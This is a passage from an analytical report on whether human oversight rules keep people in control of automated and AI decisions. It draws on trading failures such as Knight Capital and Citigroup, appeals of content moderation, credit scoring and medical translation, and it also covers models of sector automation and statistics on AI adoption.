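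These figures probably overstate the effect among experts doing their usual work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on realistic tasks, and the other studies of that kind found much weaker evidence of the bias. But the bias could be stronger at work than in an experiment that lasts an hour, because an employee may see correct advice for months before the first serious mistake.

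### The moral crumple zone

A person who has lost most of her control can still be blamed for a failure she had limited power to prevent. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In this case, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation at her expense.

Her examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and control passed to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots mostly monitor the automation. The cockpit design also kept each pilot from seeing how the other was moving the controls. French investigators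 listed several causes, including system feedback and training, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane.

The pilots did make a fatal mistake, so Elish's point is about how much of the blame they deserved. American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flight the autopilot handles. The autopilot meets its certification standards as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so under these rules a failed handover counts as the pilot's failure.

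Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the operators had no way to see the malfunction, and that investigators had already blamed the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public. Her evidence is a handful of famous accidents, so it can't show how common moral crumple zones are.

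One could form around post-editors and code reviewers. A translator who misses a machine's error is still the person who delivered the text, as is a developer who approves a faulty change without comment still the person who approved it. In the Air Canada case, by contrast, no employee checked the chatbot's answers before the customer saw them, and the tribunal held the airline responsible. A company that wants to avoid such rulings may therefore have a reason to keep employing someone whose approval changes little.

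### Authority that moved to other people

This report has so far counted every decision taken from an official, broker or translator as a loss, though their managers may see it as a gain in control. The Dutch officials used their discretion to give girls smaller grants because girls could sew their own clothes, and their department head once turned down a student because he had arrived by car. A computer that applies the income rules does neither, and setting those rules for every student may give parliament more control over grants than it had when hundreds of officials interpreted its wishes.

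Douek (2022) similarly argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that the important decisions on online platforms come before any single case, and that reviewing posts one by one produces "accountability theatre". The sharp drop in moderation on Instagram after Meta's managers relaxed the rules supports her argument, since no individual moderator ever had that much power over what people could post.

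This argument depends on the software applying the rule its owner intended. In the Netherlands, system designers had to turn the law into definitions and decision trees. Before an administrative court rejected their version of the travel expenses scheme, these unelected designers' reading of the law had determined what students received. The court could at least compare a written rule with the law. Modern AI systems learn many of their rules from data, and nobody can read those rules in the same way, so a manager who sets the goal can be less sure what the system will do.

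Authority can also move to managers, owners or vendors. According to *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), organisations that adopt AI can let workers use their own judgement or centralise decisions in management. In share trading, the designers at a single provider shape how hundreds of institutions place their orders. Changes like these move authority from many people to a few, which fits Davidson's worry about concentrated power better than the idea that humans as a group are losing control.

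Observers could tell these possibilities apart by changing one thing at a time. If managers change an instruction and the outcomes change as they predicted, the managers have real authority. The prediction matters because people can disturb a system they don't control. If outcomes shift after a vendor updates its model, although the managers changed nothing, the vendor holds some of the authority. If neither the managers nor the vendor can predict the system's decisions or correct them in time, the machine holds the authority in practice.

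A trial shutdown would test whether managers can still stop using their company's software. If the company can't operate for a day without it, they can switch it off in theory but probably won't. It would also help to know how often managers follow the software's recommendations when they disagree with them, and whether they have good reason to. Companies seldom publish any of this.

### Which loss employment statistics can detect

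Employment statistics can detect displacement, but they do so late and often miss freelancers, subcontractors and falling rates. They can't detect the loss of decision authority, so they can't separate the left column of the grid from the right. They would count a Dutch official who judged each student and one who pressed a button as having the same job. If companies keep people on mainly to take the blame, the statistics will still count those people as employed.

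The two losses may still be linked in the long run, as the gradual disempowerment argument implies. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and that workers can strike or avoid certain industries. Workers would lose this leverage if AI made most of their labour unnecessary. A large and lasting fall in employment would therefore also be a warning about authority, though about workers' general influence rather than any particular decision.

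Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder path, on which GDP grows and people live comfortably on investments or government payments while their part in economic decisions shrinks. The national accounts would show labour's share of national income falling on that path, but finding out who was making the decisions would still require examining the decisions themselves.

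## Oversight rules and whether they kept humans in control

A shop that lets AI answer its customers can keep people in control by capping the refunds the AI may grant, having an employee approve each refund, or letting unhappy customers complain to a person afterwards. Regulators have used versions of all three. Stock trading rules rely mainly on limits set in advance, content moderation rules on appeals afterwards, and medical translation rules on human review of each text.

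Limits, review and appeal all formally give people the final say. A better test of control is whether people prevented or corrected the software's errors. The evidence for that is what the limits stopped, how many decisions people reversed on review or appeal, and whether those reversals were right.

### The flash crash of May 2010

At 2:32pm on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time, according to the US regulators' account quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

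With this setting, the algorithm sold faster whenever other people traded more. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next minute was 1,800, and if alarmed traders doubled the volume, the target rose to 3,600.

High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts, but Kirilenko and colleagues found that they and other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 between them. That was far too few to absorb the selling by longer-term investors, who by 2:45pm had sold about 80,000 contracts and bought only 50,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets bought E-minis and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

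At 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts remained, less than 1% of that morning's level. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could enter and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and by 3:08pm the E-mini had nearly returned to its earlier price.

Some individual shares kept falling after the pause. Between 2:40pm and 3pm, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40pm levels. The circuit breakers that halt the whole US stock market never triggered, as Benzinga's *SEC Report* notes.

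Five seconds is too short for a fund's managers to discuss anything. If the pause worked, it was because the exchange had chosen its trigger and length beforehand. Buyers might have returned without it, since prices were very low, but shares without such a pause fell further, which suggests that it helped.

Closer supervision of individual programs might not have prevented the 2010 flash crash. According to the Congressional Research Service, regulators concluded that high-frequency trading didn't cause the crash but may have made it worse. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders followed the same trading pattern during the crash as on the three days before, so a supervisor watching them for unusual behaviour would have had little to report.

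### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In November 2010 the SEC adopted its market access rule, 15c3-5. It requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls reasonably designed to stop erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must review these controls every year, and their chief executives must certify them.

Knight Capital, a broker involved in about 10% of US share trading, had been subject to the rule for about a year when its order router failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg split large orders into small ones and relied on a counter to stop once it had traded enough. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power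 Peg.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on its servers, but a technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. On the missed server, that switch still started Power Peg, which couldn't stop.

Knight could have noticed the problem before the market opened. From 8:01am, its system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

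After trading began at 9:30am, the faulty server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked that limit to anything that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display the limit. The technicians then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

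Within 45 minutes, Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

People could have intervened throughout, and when they did, they made things worse. The episode is better evidence about the rule than about human judgement, because Knight had no procedure telling its technicians when to disconnect a failing system. Knight's staff had reviewed the company's controls mostly by listing them and confirming that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router failed. The chief executive then signed a certificate saying that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule, instead of certifying that it complied, and nobody noticed the mistake.

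Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule, less than 3% of the $460 million it had already lost in the failure. If the prospect of such a loss hadn't persuaded Knight to connect its limits to its router, the prospect of a larger fine might not have either.

### Price bands, hard blocks and soft blocks

Exchanges can also limit the damage when a broker's own controls fail. In May 2010 the SEC worked with them on a rule to pause trading in a share if its price moved beyond a set limit. US exchanges later replaced this with price bands, which prevent trades too far from a share's recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share halts for five minutes.

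Price bands probably wouldn't have stopped most of Knight's trades. Only 37 of the 154 stocks had both a price move of over 10% and more than half of their volume from Knight's mistaken trades. In the others, the market could absorb the trades at fairly normal prices while Knight's losses grew. A broker therefore still needs limits on its own orders.

The EU sets out these controls in more detail than the US does. MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, has a technical standard called RTS 6 that requires firms to check orders before sending them. The checks cover an order's price, value and volume, the number of messages a firm sends, and how often a strategy repeats itself. The check on repetition could have caught Knight's router, which kept trying to fill the same 212 orders. Risk staff who are independent of the trader must also monitor the algorithms in real time, and firms must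 have a "kill" function that cancels their outstanding orders.

ESMA's February 2026 briefing distinguishes between hard and soft blocks on orders. A hard block stops an order, and a trader may not override it, even with someone else's consent. The firm must first review the limit, with its risk and compliance staff involved. A soft block gives a warning at a lower threshold, and the trader may override it.

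Firms must have hard blocks. ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks but does not require them. It also recommends making soft blocks take a little effort to override, for example by having the trader enter the order again. ESMA (2026) describes the briefing as non-binding, but the underlying RTS 6 requirements are law.

A hard block keeps people in control by having them set the limit in advance, when they have time to think and colleagues can disagree. It also stops some legitimate orders, so traders have a reason to want the limit set high. ESMA asks firms to record how often each limit triggers and to recalibrate the limits regularly. A limit that never triggers may be set correctly, or it may be too loose to stop bad orders.

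### Citigroup's 711 warnings

ESMA's briefing came from a review that followed a flash crash in Nordic markets on the morning of 2 May 2022. The crash happened when a Citigroup trader in London tried to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, the UK's markets regulator, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the one for their value. At about $7,684 a unit, this created orders for $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

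The trader checked the result but looked at only one figure, which should have shown the value of the orders. Because a price feed was missing, the software used a price of −1. Multiplied by 58 million units, this gave −58 million, the number the trader expected to see.

The software then displayed 711 warnings in a single box, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the soft warnings at once without reading the whole list. One warning should have given the total value, but it showed the value as unavailable for lack of market data. A final box did show the total, about $196 billion by then, and the trader clicked "OK".

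| Stage | Effect on the $444 billion of orders |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks | Stopped $248 billion |
| Soft warnings | Stopped nothing, because the trader overrode them |
| Final confirmation | Stopped nothing, because the trader accepted it |
| Checks on entering the trading system | Rejected $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | Suspended $163 billion |
| Monitoring teams | Stopped nothing |
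| The trader's cancellation after 14 minutes | Ended the remaining orders, about $25 billion |

Automatic controls blocked or suspended 94% of the orders by value, while the warnings to the trader stopped none. The algorithm was also spreading the sales over the day, so Citigroup had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled. An index of European shares outside the UK still fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

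Yet the trader discovered the mistake. At 9:07am the trader opened a separate risk screen, expecting a positive position of $1.075 billion, and saw a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. The screen worked better than 711 warnings, probably because it showed one obviously wrong number from a different system.

The staff monitoring for such mistakes were less successful. Because of planned leave, the usual monitoring team had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the order. That desk received 284 alerts about large orders and escalated none, and it phoned others in the bank to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and the team sent its email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

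The hard blocks were also too weak. Citigroup's New York desk had blocked groups of orders above a certain total value since 2013, and the limit was $4 billion by the time of the incident. The London desk had no such block, and the FCA concluded that one would have prevented the whole incident. Citigroup had also loosened a limit on price movements from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

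Citigroup added the missing block 11 days after the trade. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, fined it another £33.9 million (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024). This was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers that advised the PRA.

### Appeals against moderation decisions

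The Digital Services Act lets platforms fully automate their first decision about a post, but not their decisions on complaints. Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain free of charge, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions on those complaints. If software removes the Lyon man's video, he has a right to some human involvement only if he complains. The rule doesn't specify how long a reviewer must spend on his case or how much she may rely on software.

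*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that by February 2026 platforms had reversed nearly 50 million of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. No other oversight rule discussed here has a comparable record of changed outcomes. But the total doesn't show how many of those reversals people decided themselves and how many they approved on software's advice.

The reversal rate of about 30% also doesn't measure the error rate across all moderation decisions, because users choose which decisions to appeal. Suppose a platform makes a million decisions and judges every appeal correctly. If 1% of the decisions are wrong, and users appeal 3,000 of the 10,000 wrong ones and 7,000 of the 990,000 right ones, the platform reverses 30% of the appealed decisions. If 20% are wrong, and users appeal 12,000 of the 200,000 wrong ones and 28,000 of the 800,000 right ones, it still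 reverses 30% of the appealed decisions.

The true error rate could therefore be far below 30%, or above it if many people with good grounds never appeal. A reversal may not mean the first decision was wrong, because the platform may have changed its rules or received new information. To estimate the error rate, someone would have to review a random sample of all decisions, including those to leave posts up.

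Users probably appeal only a small share of decisions. Platforms recorded 3.8 billion decisions in the six months to September 2026. Even if all 165 million appeals had concerned decisions from those six months, users would have appealed about 4% of them.

Users who lose an appeal can go to an independent dispute body under Article 21. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, says in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that between April 2025 and March 2026 it disagreed with the platforms in 59% of the roughly 2,900 cases in which it could review the content. It overturned 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave up posts that someone had reported. These cases aren't a random sample, but they show that outside reviewers often reach a different conclusion when applying the platform's own rules.

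In 72% of its decisions, however, the centre ruled for the user by default, without anyone there reviewing the content, because the platform hadn't supplied it. Users won 88% of all decisions, but that figure includes these default rulings, which make the process look much more effective than it was. Platforms don't have to follow the centre's decisions, and the centre doesn't consistently find out whether they did.

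Suspended users have particular trouble getting a review. They submitted more than 5,000 eligible disputes, but the centre received the content it needed to make a decision in fewer than 150 of them. Its decisions of all kinds took 65 days on average, which may be acceptable in a dispute over a holiday photo but not for a shop that sells through its Instagram account.

### Credit, medical translation and human agents

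Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid EU limits on automated decisions by having an employee sign each one. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

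The ruling is based on what determined the outcome rather than on who had formal authority, a distinction Aghion and Tirole also made. A bank that employs people to approve loans may still fall under Article 22 if they almost always follow the score. But there is no official count of how often people have used Article 22 to get a refusal reversed, so its practical effect is much less clear than that of the DSA's appeals.

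A 2024 US rule under the Affordable Care Act requires human review of some machine translations before they can cause harm. Hospitals and health insurers must have a qualified human translator review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights or benefits, if accuracy is essential, or if the language is complex or technical. A surgical consent form would need this review, but a parking notice probably wouldn't.

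Having translators review a hospital's machine translations is a promising use of human review because they can read the original, work out the right translation without the machine, and correct errors before a patient acts on them. But the rule doesn't guarantee them enough time. A hospital could comply while paying the low post-editing rates that lead translators to check quickly, and no one has published figures on how many errors these reviews catch.

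Customer-service laws mostly protect access to a person. Under EU rules that took effect in June 2026, people buying financial services online can ask for a human if the company uses a chatbot. They can do this before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. A Spanish law passed in December 2025 gives customers of large companies a right to speak to a person. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2025, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would require companies to disclose their use of AI and, on request, transfer callers to a human agent in the US.

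Reaching a human agent is of little use if the agent can't change the outcome. If a shop's human agents had the same $50 refund limit as its AI, a customer returning $120 boots could insist on a human and still be refused. A stronger law would require the company to connect the customer to someone authorized to grant the refund.

### Ben Green's case against oversight mandates

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight often does more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found that people mostly cannot oversee algorithms as the policies expect, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them.

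The evidence on automation bias supports Green's claim about people's abilities. Working conditions make the bias worse. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, reports Green as saying that reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

His other claim implies that a useless safeguard can be worse than none. Suppose a city is considering software that predicts which defendants will miss their trial, and learns that it is often wrong. The city might refuse to buy it, but if a judge has to review each prediction, officials may feel safe enough to go ahead. If the judge then nearly always follows the software, the review requirement has exposed defendants to a tool that the city would otherwise have rejected. The city and the vendor can also blame the judge when something goes wrong.

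Green wants institutions to take over the main responsibility. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Overseers do sometimes catch errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-abuse hotline whose staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family, so they could form their own view. Removing staff from the decision would have let more of the software's errors through.

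Institutional review can fail much as an individual reviewer can. Knight's reviews never identified the danger in its router. Green's version would be more demanding because it requires evidence and involves outsiders, but a city council that must approve dozens of algorithms a year could also approve them without much thought.

Green's critique is convincing against rules that merely require a person to be present, and Citigroup's soft warnings illustrate the problem. The critique is less convincing against review by people who have their own information, enough time and the power to change the result. His demand for evidence would help tell the two apart before an agency relies on either.

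### Matching the rule to speed and volume

Whether people can review every decision depends partly on how many reviewers that would take. The number needed is *N* × *t* / *h*, where *N* is the number of decisions in a period, *t* is the time a proper review takes, and *h* is the hours one employee works in that period.

Platforms would need about 75,000 full-time reviewers to spend one minute on each of the 3.8 billion moderation decisions in a half-year. They would need only about 800 to spend a minute on each of 165 million appeals over two years, or about 4,000 to spend five minutes. Appeals suit moderation reasonably well because they require far fewer reviewers, the affected user usually knows about the decision, and the platform can restore the post. They suit it less well when someone loses income while waiting, or when the harm comes from a post the platform left up.

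No number of reviewers could have kept up with Knight's router, which made about 1,500 trades a second. Appealing the trades afterward wouldn't have helped much either, because Knight had already bought the shares and the sellers were entitled to their money. Only limits set in advance can control decisions made at this speed, and they have to stop the system without waiting for anyone to read a warning.

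A hospital that translates 40 discharge letters a day could have a translator review every one. If each review takes 15 minutes, that is ten hours of work a day, which two translators could share. The hospital has no good reason to rely on appeals instead, because a patient who can't read the original may not discover a wrong dose until it has harmed her.

Benefits offices handle more cases than the hospital, but they could let software approve claims and leave refusals to people. If an office receives 100,000 claims a year and the software would refuse 10,000, spending half an hour reviewing each of those would take 5,000 hours, which is the work of about three full-time employees. The office could then pay for a person to examine a family's circumstances before its rent money stops. It would still need to sample the approvals for fraud and overpayments.

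## Why the first sectors to automate may not resemble the rest

Hospitals make far fewer decisions than online platforms do, and medical mistakes are harder to undo. If differences like these explain why platforms automated early, the pace of automation in content moderation is a poor guide to the pace in medicine.

### Six traits of the early sectors

Six traits might explain why some sectors automated before others, although none of them fits every early sector. They are digital inputs, a high volume of cases, fast feedback on work quality, errors that do little harm or are easy to reverse, few licensing barriers, and a single buyer able to reorganise the work.

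| Trait | An early sector with it | An early sector without it | Medicine and law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital inputs | Content moderation | Telephone exchanges before dialling | Scans and contracts are digital, but a physical examination isn't |
| High volume of similar cases | Content moderation | Software, where tasks vary widely | High for scans, low for trials |
| Fast feedback | Software with automatic tests | Translation, where the client often can't read the result | Slow, since a missed tumour may take years to show |
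| Cheap or reversible errors | Content moderation | Stock trading | Often neither |
| Few licensing barriers | Translation | Stock trading | Both professions need licences |
| A single buyer able to reorganise the work | Telephone exchanges | Stock trading | Hospitals, doctors, insurers and clients all have a say |

Digital inputs come closest to being necessary for automation, but companies can create them, as AT&T did by having customers dial numbers. They also aren't sufficient, since radiologists kept reading scans long after the scans became digital.

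Volume matters because adapting a system to a job has an upfront cost. If adaptation costs $2 million and each automated case saves $4, the system recovers its cost after 500,000 cases. Platforms in the EU record that many moderation decisions in about half an hour, while a hospital that translates 40 discharge letters a day would need 34 years. But if a general-purpose AI model cut the cost of adaptation to $20,000, the hospital would need only four months. High volume may therefore matter much less in future than it did for the early sectors.

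Fast feedback seems to affect how long a machine can work alone more than whether a sector automates. Automatic tests let coding agents run overnight, but translation agencies automated without any equivalent tests.

Stock trading automated early even though its errors could be expensive and its firms needed licences. Knight Capital couldn't reverse its expensive mistaken trades, but the loss fell mainly on the company that had installed the software, whereas a patient suffers if a hospital's software suggests the wrong dose. The licensing rules for trading firms didn't require a person to make each trade. Medical licensing reserves many acts for people, so a hospital can't replace the doctor just because the software has improved. It may be more useful to ask who bears the loss and whether the law requires a person than how large the errors are or how many rules exist.

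Having a single buyer looks like the weakest of the six traits. AT&T controlled most of its market and still took decades to automate. Trading had many competing firms and automated faster, after new rules changed how they all competed.

These six yes-or-no traits allow 64 combinations, but there are only seven early sectors to test them on: bank counters, telephone exchanges, trading, translation, moderation, customer service and software. A rule based on the traits may fit all seven by chance and fail for the next sector to automate.

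Medicine is slow to delegate decisions to AI, but its use of AI is slightly above average. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, from the health consultancy Kent Applied, cites US Census Bureau figures showing that 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, compared with 24.6% of all businesses with employees. Within the sector, AI was about twice as common in outpatient care, such as doctors' offices, as in nursing homes and similar facilities. These figures count any use, so a clinic that drafts appointment letters with AI counts as a user even if its doctors make every diagnosis. How much medicine delegates decisions to AI is harder to measure.

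### Counting only the sectors that have finished

Suppose ten sectors start delegating decisions to AI in the same year and take 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 20, 25, 30, 40 and 50 years to hand over half of them. By year 10, an observer sees three sectors that have reached this point, after an average of 6 years. The average for all ten is 21.1 years. Her measurements are correct, but her average is lower because it includes only the sectors that got there within ten years.

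Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still well. They still count those patients, because the time each has stayed well is also information. The observer could similarly add up the years that all ten sectors have spent so far and divide by the number that have finished. In year 10, the three finished sectors account for 18 years and the other seven for 10 years each, a total of 88. Dividing by three gives 29.3 years.

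| Year of observation | Sectors finished | Average of the finished sectors | Estimate that includes the unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 6.0 years | 29.3 years |
| 20 | 6 | 11.0 years | 24.3 years |
| 30 | 8 | 15.1 years | 22.6 years |
| 50 | 10 | 21.1 years | 21.1 years |

The corrected estimate starts too high in this example, but it is closer to the truth at every date before year 50. It assumes that each unfinished sector has the same chance of finishing in a given year, which is doubtful if the remaining sectors lack the traits that made the first ones fast. It also assumes that every sector will eventually finish, but a country could decide never to let software settle half of its criminal cases.

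A sector that starts automating late may still automate quickly. One that takes 50 years to delegate half of its decisions to AI might delegate none for the first 45 years and then half in the last five. Copywriting roughly followed this pattern, changing little before ChatGPT and quickly afterwards.

### Why one human step can matter so much

Many services consist of steps that all have to go right. The economist Michael Kremer described this in his 1993 "O-ring" model, which he named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

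Suppose a property sale involves ten legal steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins the sale. If people get each step right 95% of the time, about 60% of sales succeed. If software then takes over nine of the steps and gets each right 99.9% of the time, the success rate rises to about 94%. Most of the remaining failures come from the one step that a lawyer still does.

Doing that step well is now worth more. A lawyer who gets it right 99% of the time instead of 95% used to add an average of only $252 to the value of each sale, because mistakes in the other nine steps often wasted her extra accuracy. Once software does those steps, she adds $396.

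If AI automates nine of the ten steps in a legal task, the lawyer who does the last step may become more valuable without being paid more. She can probably charge more if few people can do that step, but her fee may fall if the lawyers who used to do the other nine now compete for it.

A bottleneck like this also makes the share of steps already automated a poor guide to what comes next. If software can do nine of the ten steps in a sale, every sale still needs a lawyer until software can do the tenth. Employment in medicine or law could stay stable for years and then fall quickly, so a stable headcount isn't strong evidence that a profession is safe. The bottleneck can also disappear without better software if clients stop requiring the human step, as some translation buyers did when they dropped the post-editor.

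### Frey and Osborne's 47%

Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation is probably the best-known attempt to predict which sectors would follow. They and their colleagues classified 70 occupations by hand, counting 37 as fully automatable. A statistical model then extended these judgements to 702 occupations, using nine job characteristics related to perception and manual dexterity, creativity, and social skill, which Frey and Osborne saw as the main obstacles for machines. They classed an occupation as high risk if the model gave it a probability of automation above 70%.

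Frey and Osborne estimated in 2013 that computers could take over 47% of US jobs, perhaps within a decade or two. People often treated this as a forecast of job losses, though Frey and Osborne said they weren't estimating how many jobs would disappear. The two decades don't end until 2033.

The estimate depends heavily on assuming that everyone in an occupation does the same work. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) used survey data on what individual workers did, and the US figure dropped to 9%. One bookkeeper may spend all day entering invoices while another spends half of it with clients, so software that threatens the first job may leave the second mostly intact.

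A later study, *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (Georgieff and Milanez, 2021), compared a newer set of risk ratings with employment data from 21 countries. Over roughly the 2010s, employment grew in both groups, by 6% in high-risk occupations and 18% in low-risk ones. The ratings therefore helped predict which occupations would grow more slowly.

Frey and Osborne's ratings are less impressive for the sectors that AI changed later. They gave bank tellers a 98% probability of automation, customer service representatives 55%, translators 38% and developers of software applications about 4%. Teller jobs did decline, but software development, which they rated among the safest, became the first sector to hand long tasks to AI agents. The 4% could still be right about whole jobs, since most experienced developers are still employed. But the example shows that a ranking can fail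 when a new technology overcomes the obstacles it was based on, and a list of traits drawn up in 2026 could fail for the same reason.

### How many firms use AI

The share of US businesses with employees using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November 2026, according to Kent Applied's table.

Sectors that deal mostly in information are ahead in AI use. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports early May rates of 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail. Large firms also use AI more. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that an average of 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it in the six surveys to early October.

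Willison also describes two wording changes that complicate comparisons over time. In November 2025 the bureau stopped asking about AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function. The rate for large firms rose from about 12% that September to about 30% by February. In October 2026 an executive order led the bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its questions. The second change seems to have had little effect so far, since the overall rate was 24.6% just before it and 24.2% just after.

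Other surveys give much higher numbers. TechInformed compares the Census figure of about 18% of firms in late 2025 with estimates that about 41% of workers used generative AI for work that November and that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These figures can all be true because the first counts firms and the other two count workers. A bank with 50,000 employees adds one firm to the Census count but 50,000 people to the 78% estimate, even if most of them never use AI.

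AI use also varies widely between countries. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, ranging from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports that the Finnish share rose by 17 percentage points in a year to 55% in spring 2026, and reached 83% among firms with at least 100 employees. The rate for these larger firms is about twice that of large American firms. Different survey questions may explain some of the gap, but anyone who treated one country as typical could misjudge the timing of adoption elsewhere by many years.

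Most of this use is shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 57% of American firms with AI use it in three or fewer business functions and that 66% use it only to assist workers with their tasks. A survey of small and medium-sized companies in Europe, reported in The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), found that 42% used AI or software that helps manage staff, but only 2% fully automated decisions, which is the more relevant figure for delegation.

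### What firms report about jobs

Few firms say AI has changed how many people they employ. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said AI had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change.

Most of these firms didn't use AI, so the effect among users is larger. If every firm reporting a cut was among the 18% that used AI, about 11% of users made a cut. But the answers are noisy. Two years earlier, 5.4% of firms reported some effect on employment, although only about 5% were using AI. Some respondents must have been thinking of a broader kind of use, or guessing.

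The working paper also found that firms were more likely to report cuts if they used AI in more functions or had invested more in changing their operations. Workers' use of AI for individual tasks made no significant difference once these factors were taken into account. This is only a correlation, but it fits the history of telephone exchanges and bank branches, where jobs disappeared after companies reorganised the service.

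*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, executives expected AI to cut their firms' employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected a 0.5% increase.

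Businesses' expectations about AI are a better guide to its adoption than to its effects. According to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, businesses' forecasts of their AI use six months ahead were within 2 percentage points of actual use on average. But the researchers often found no clear link between firms' reasons for adopting AI, such as automating labour, and what happened years later.

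### The missing white-collar jobs

Employment data look worse than the firms' own answers. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

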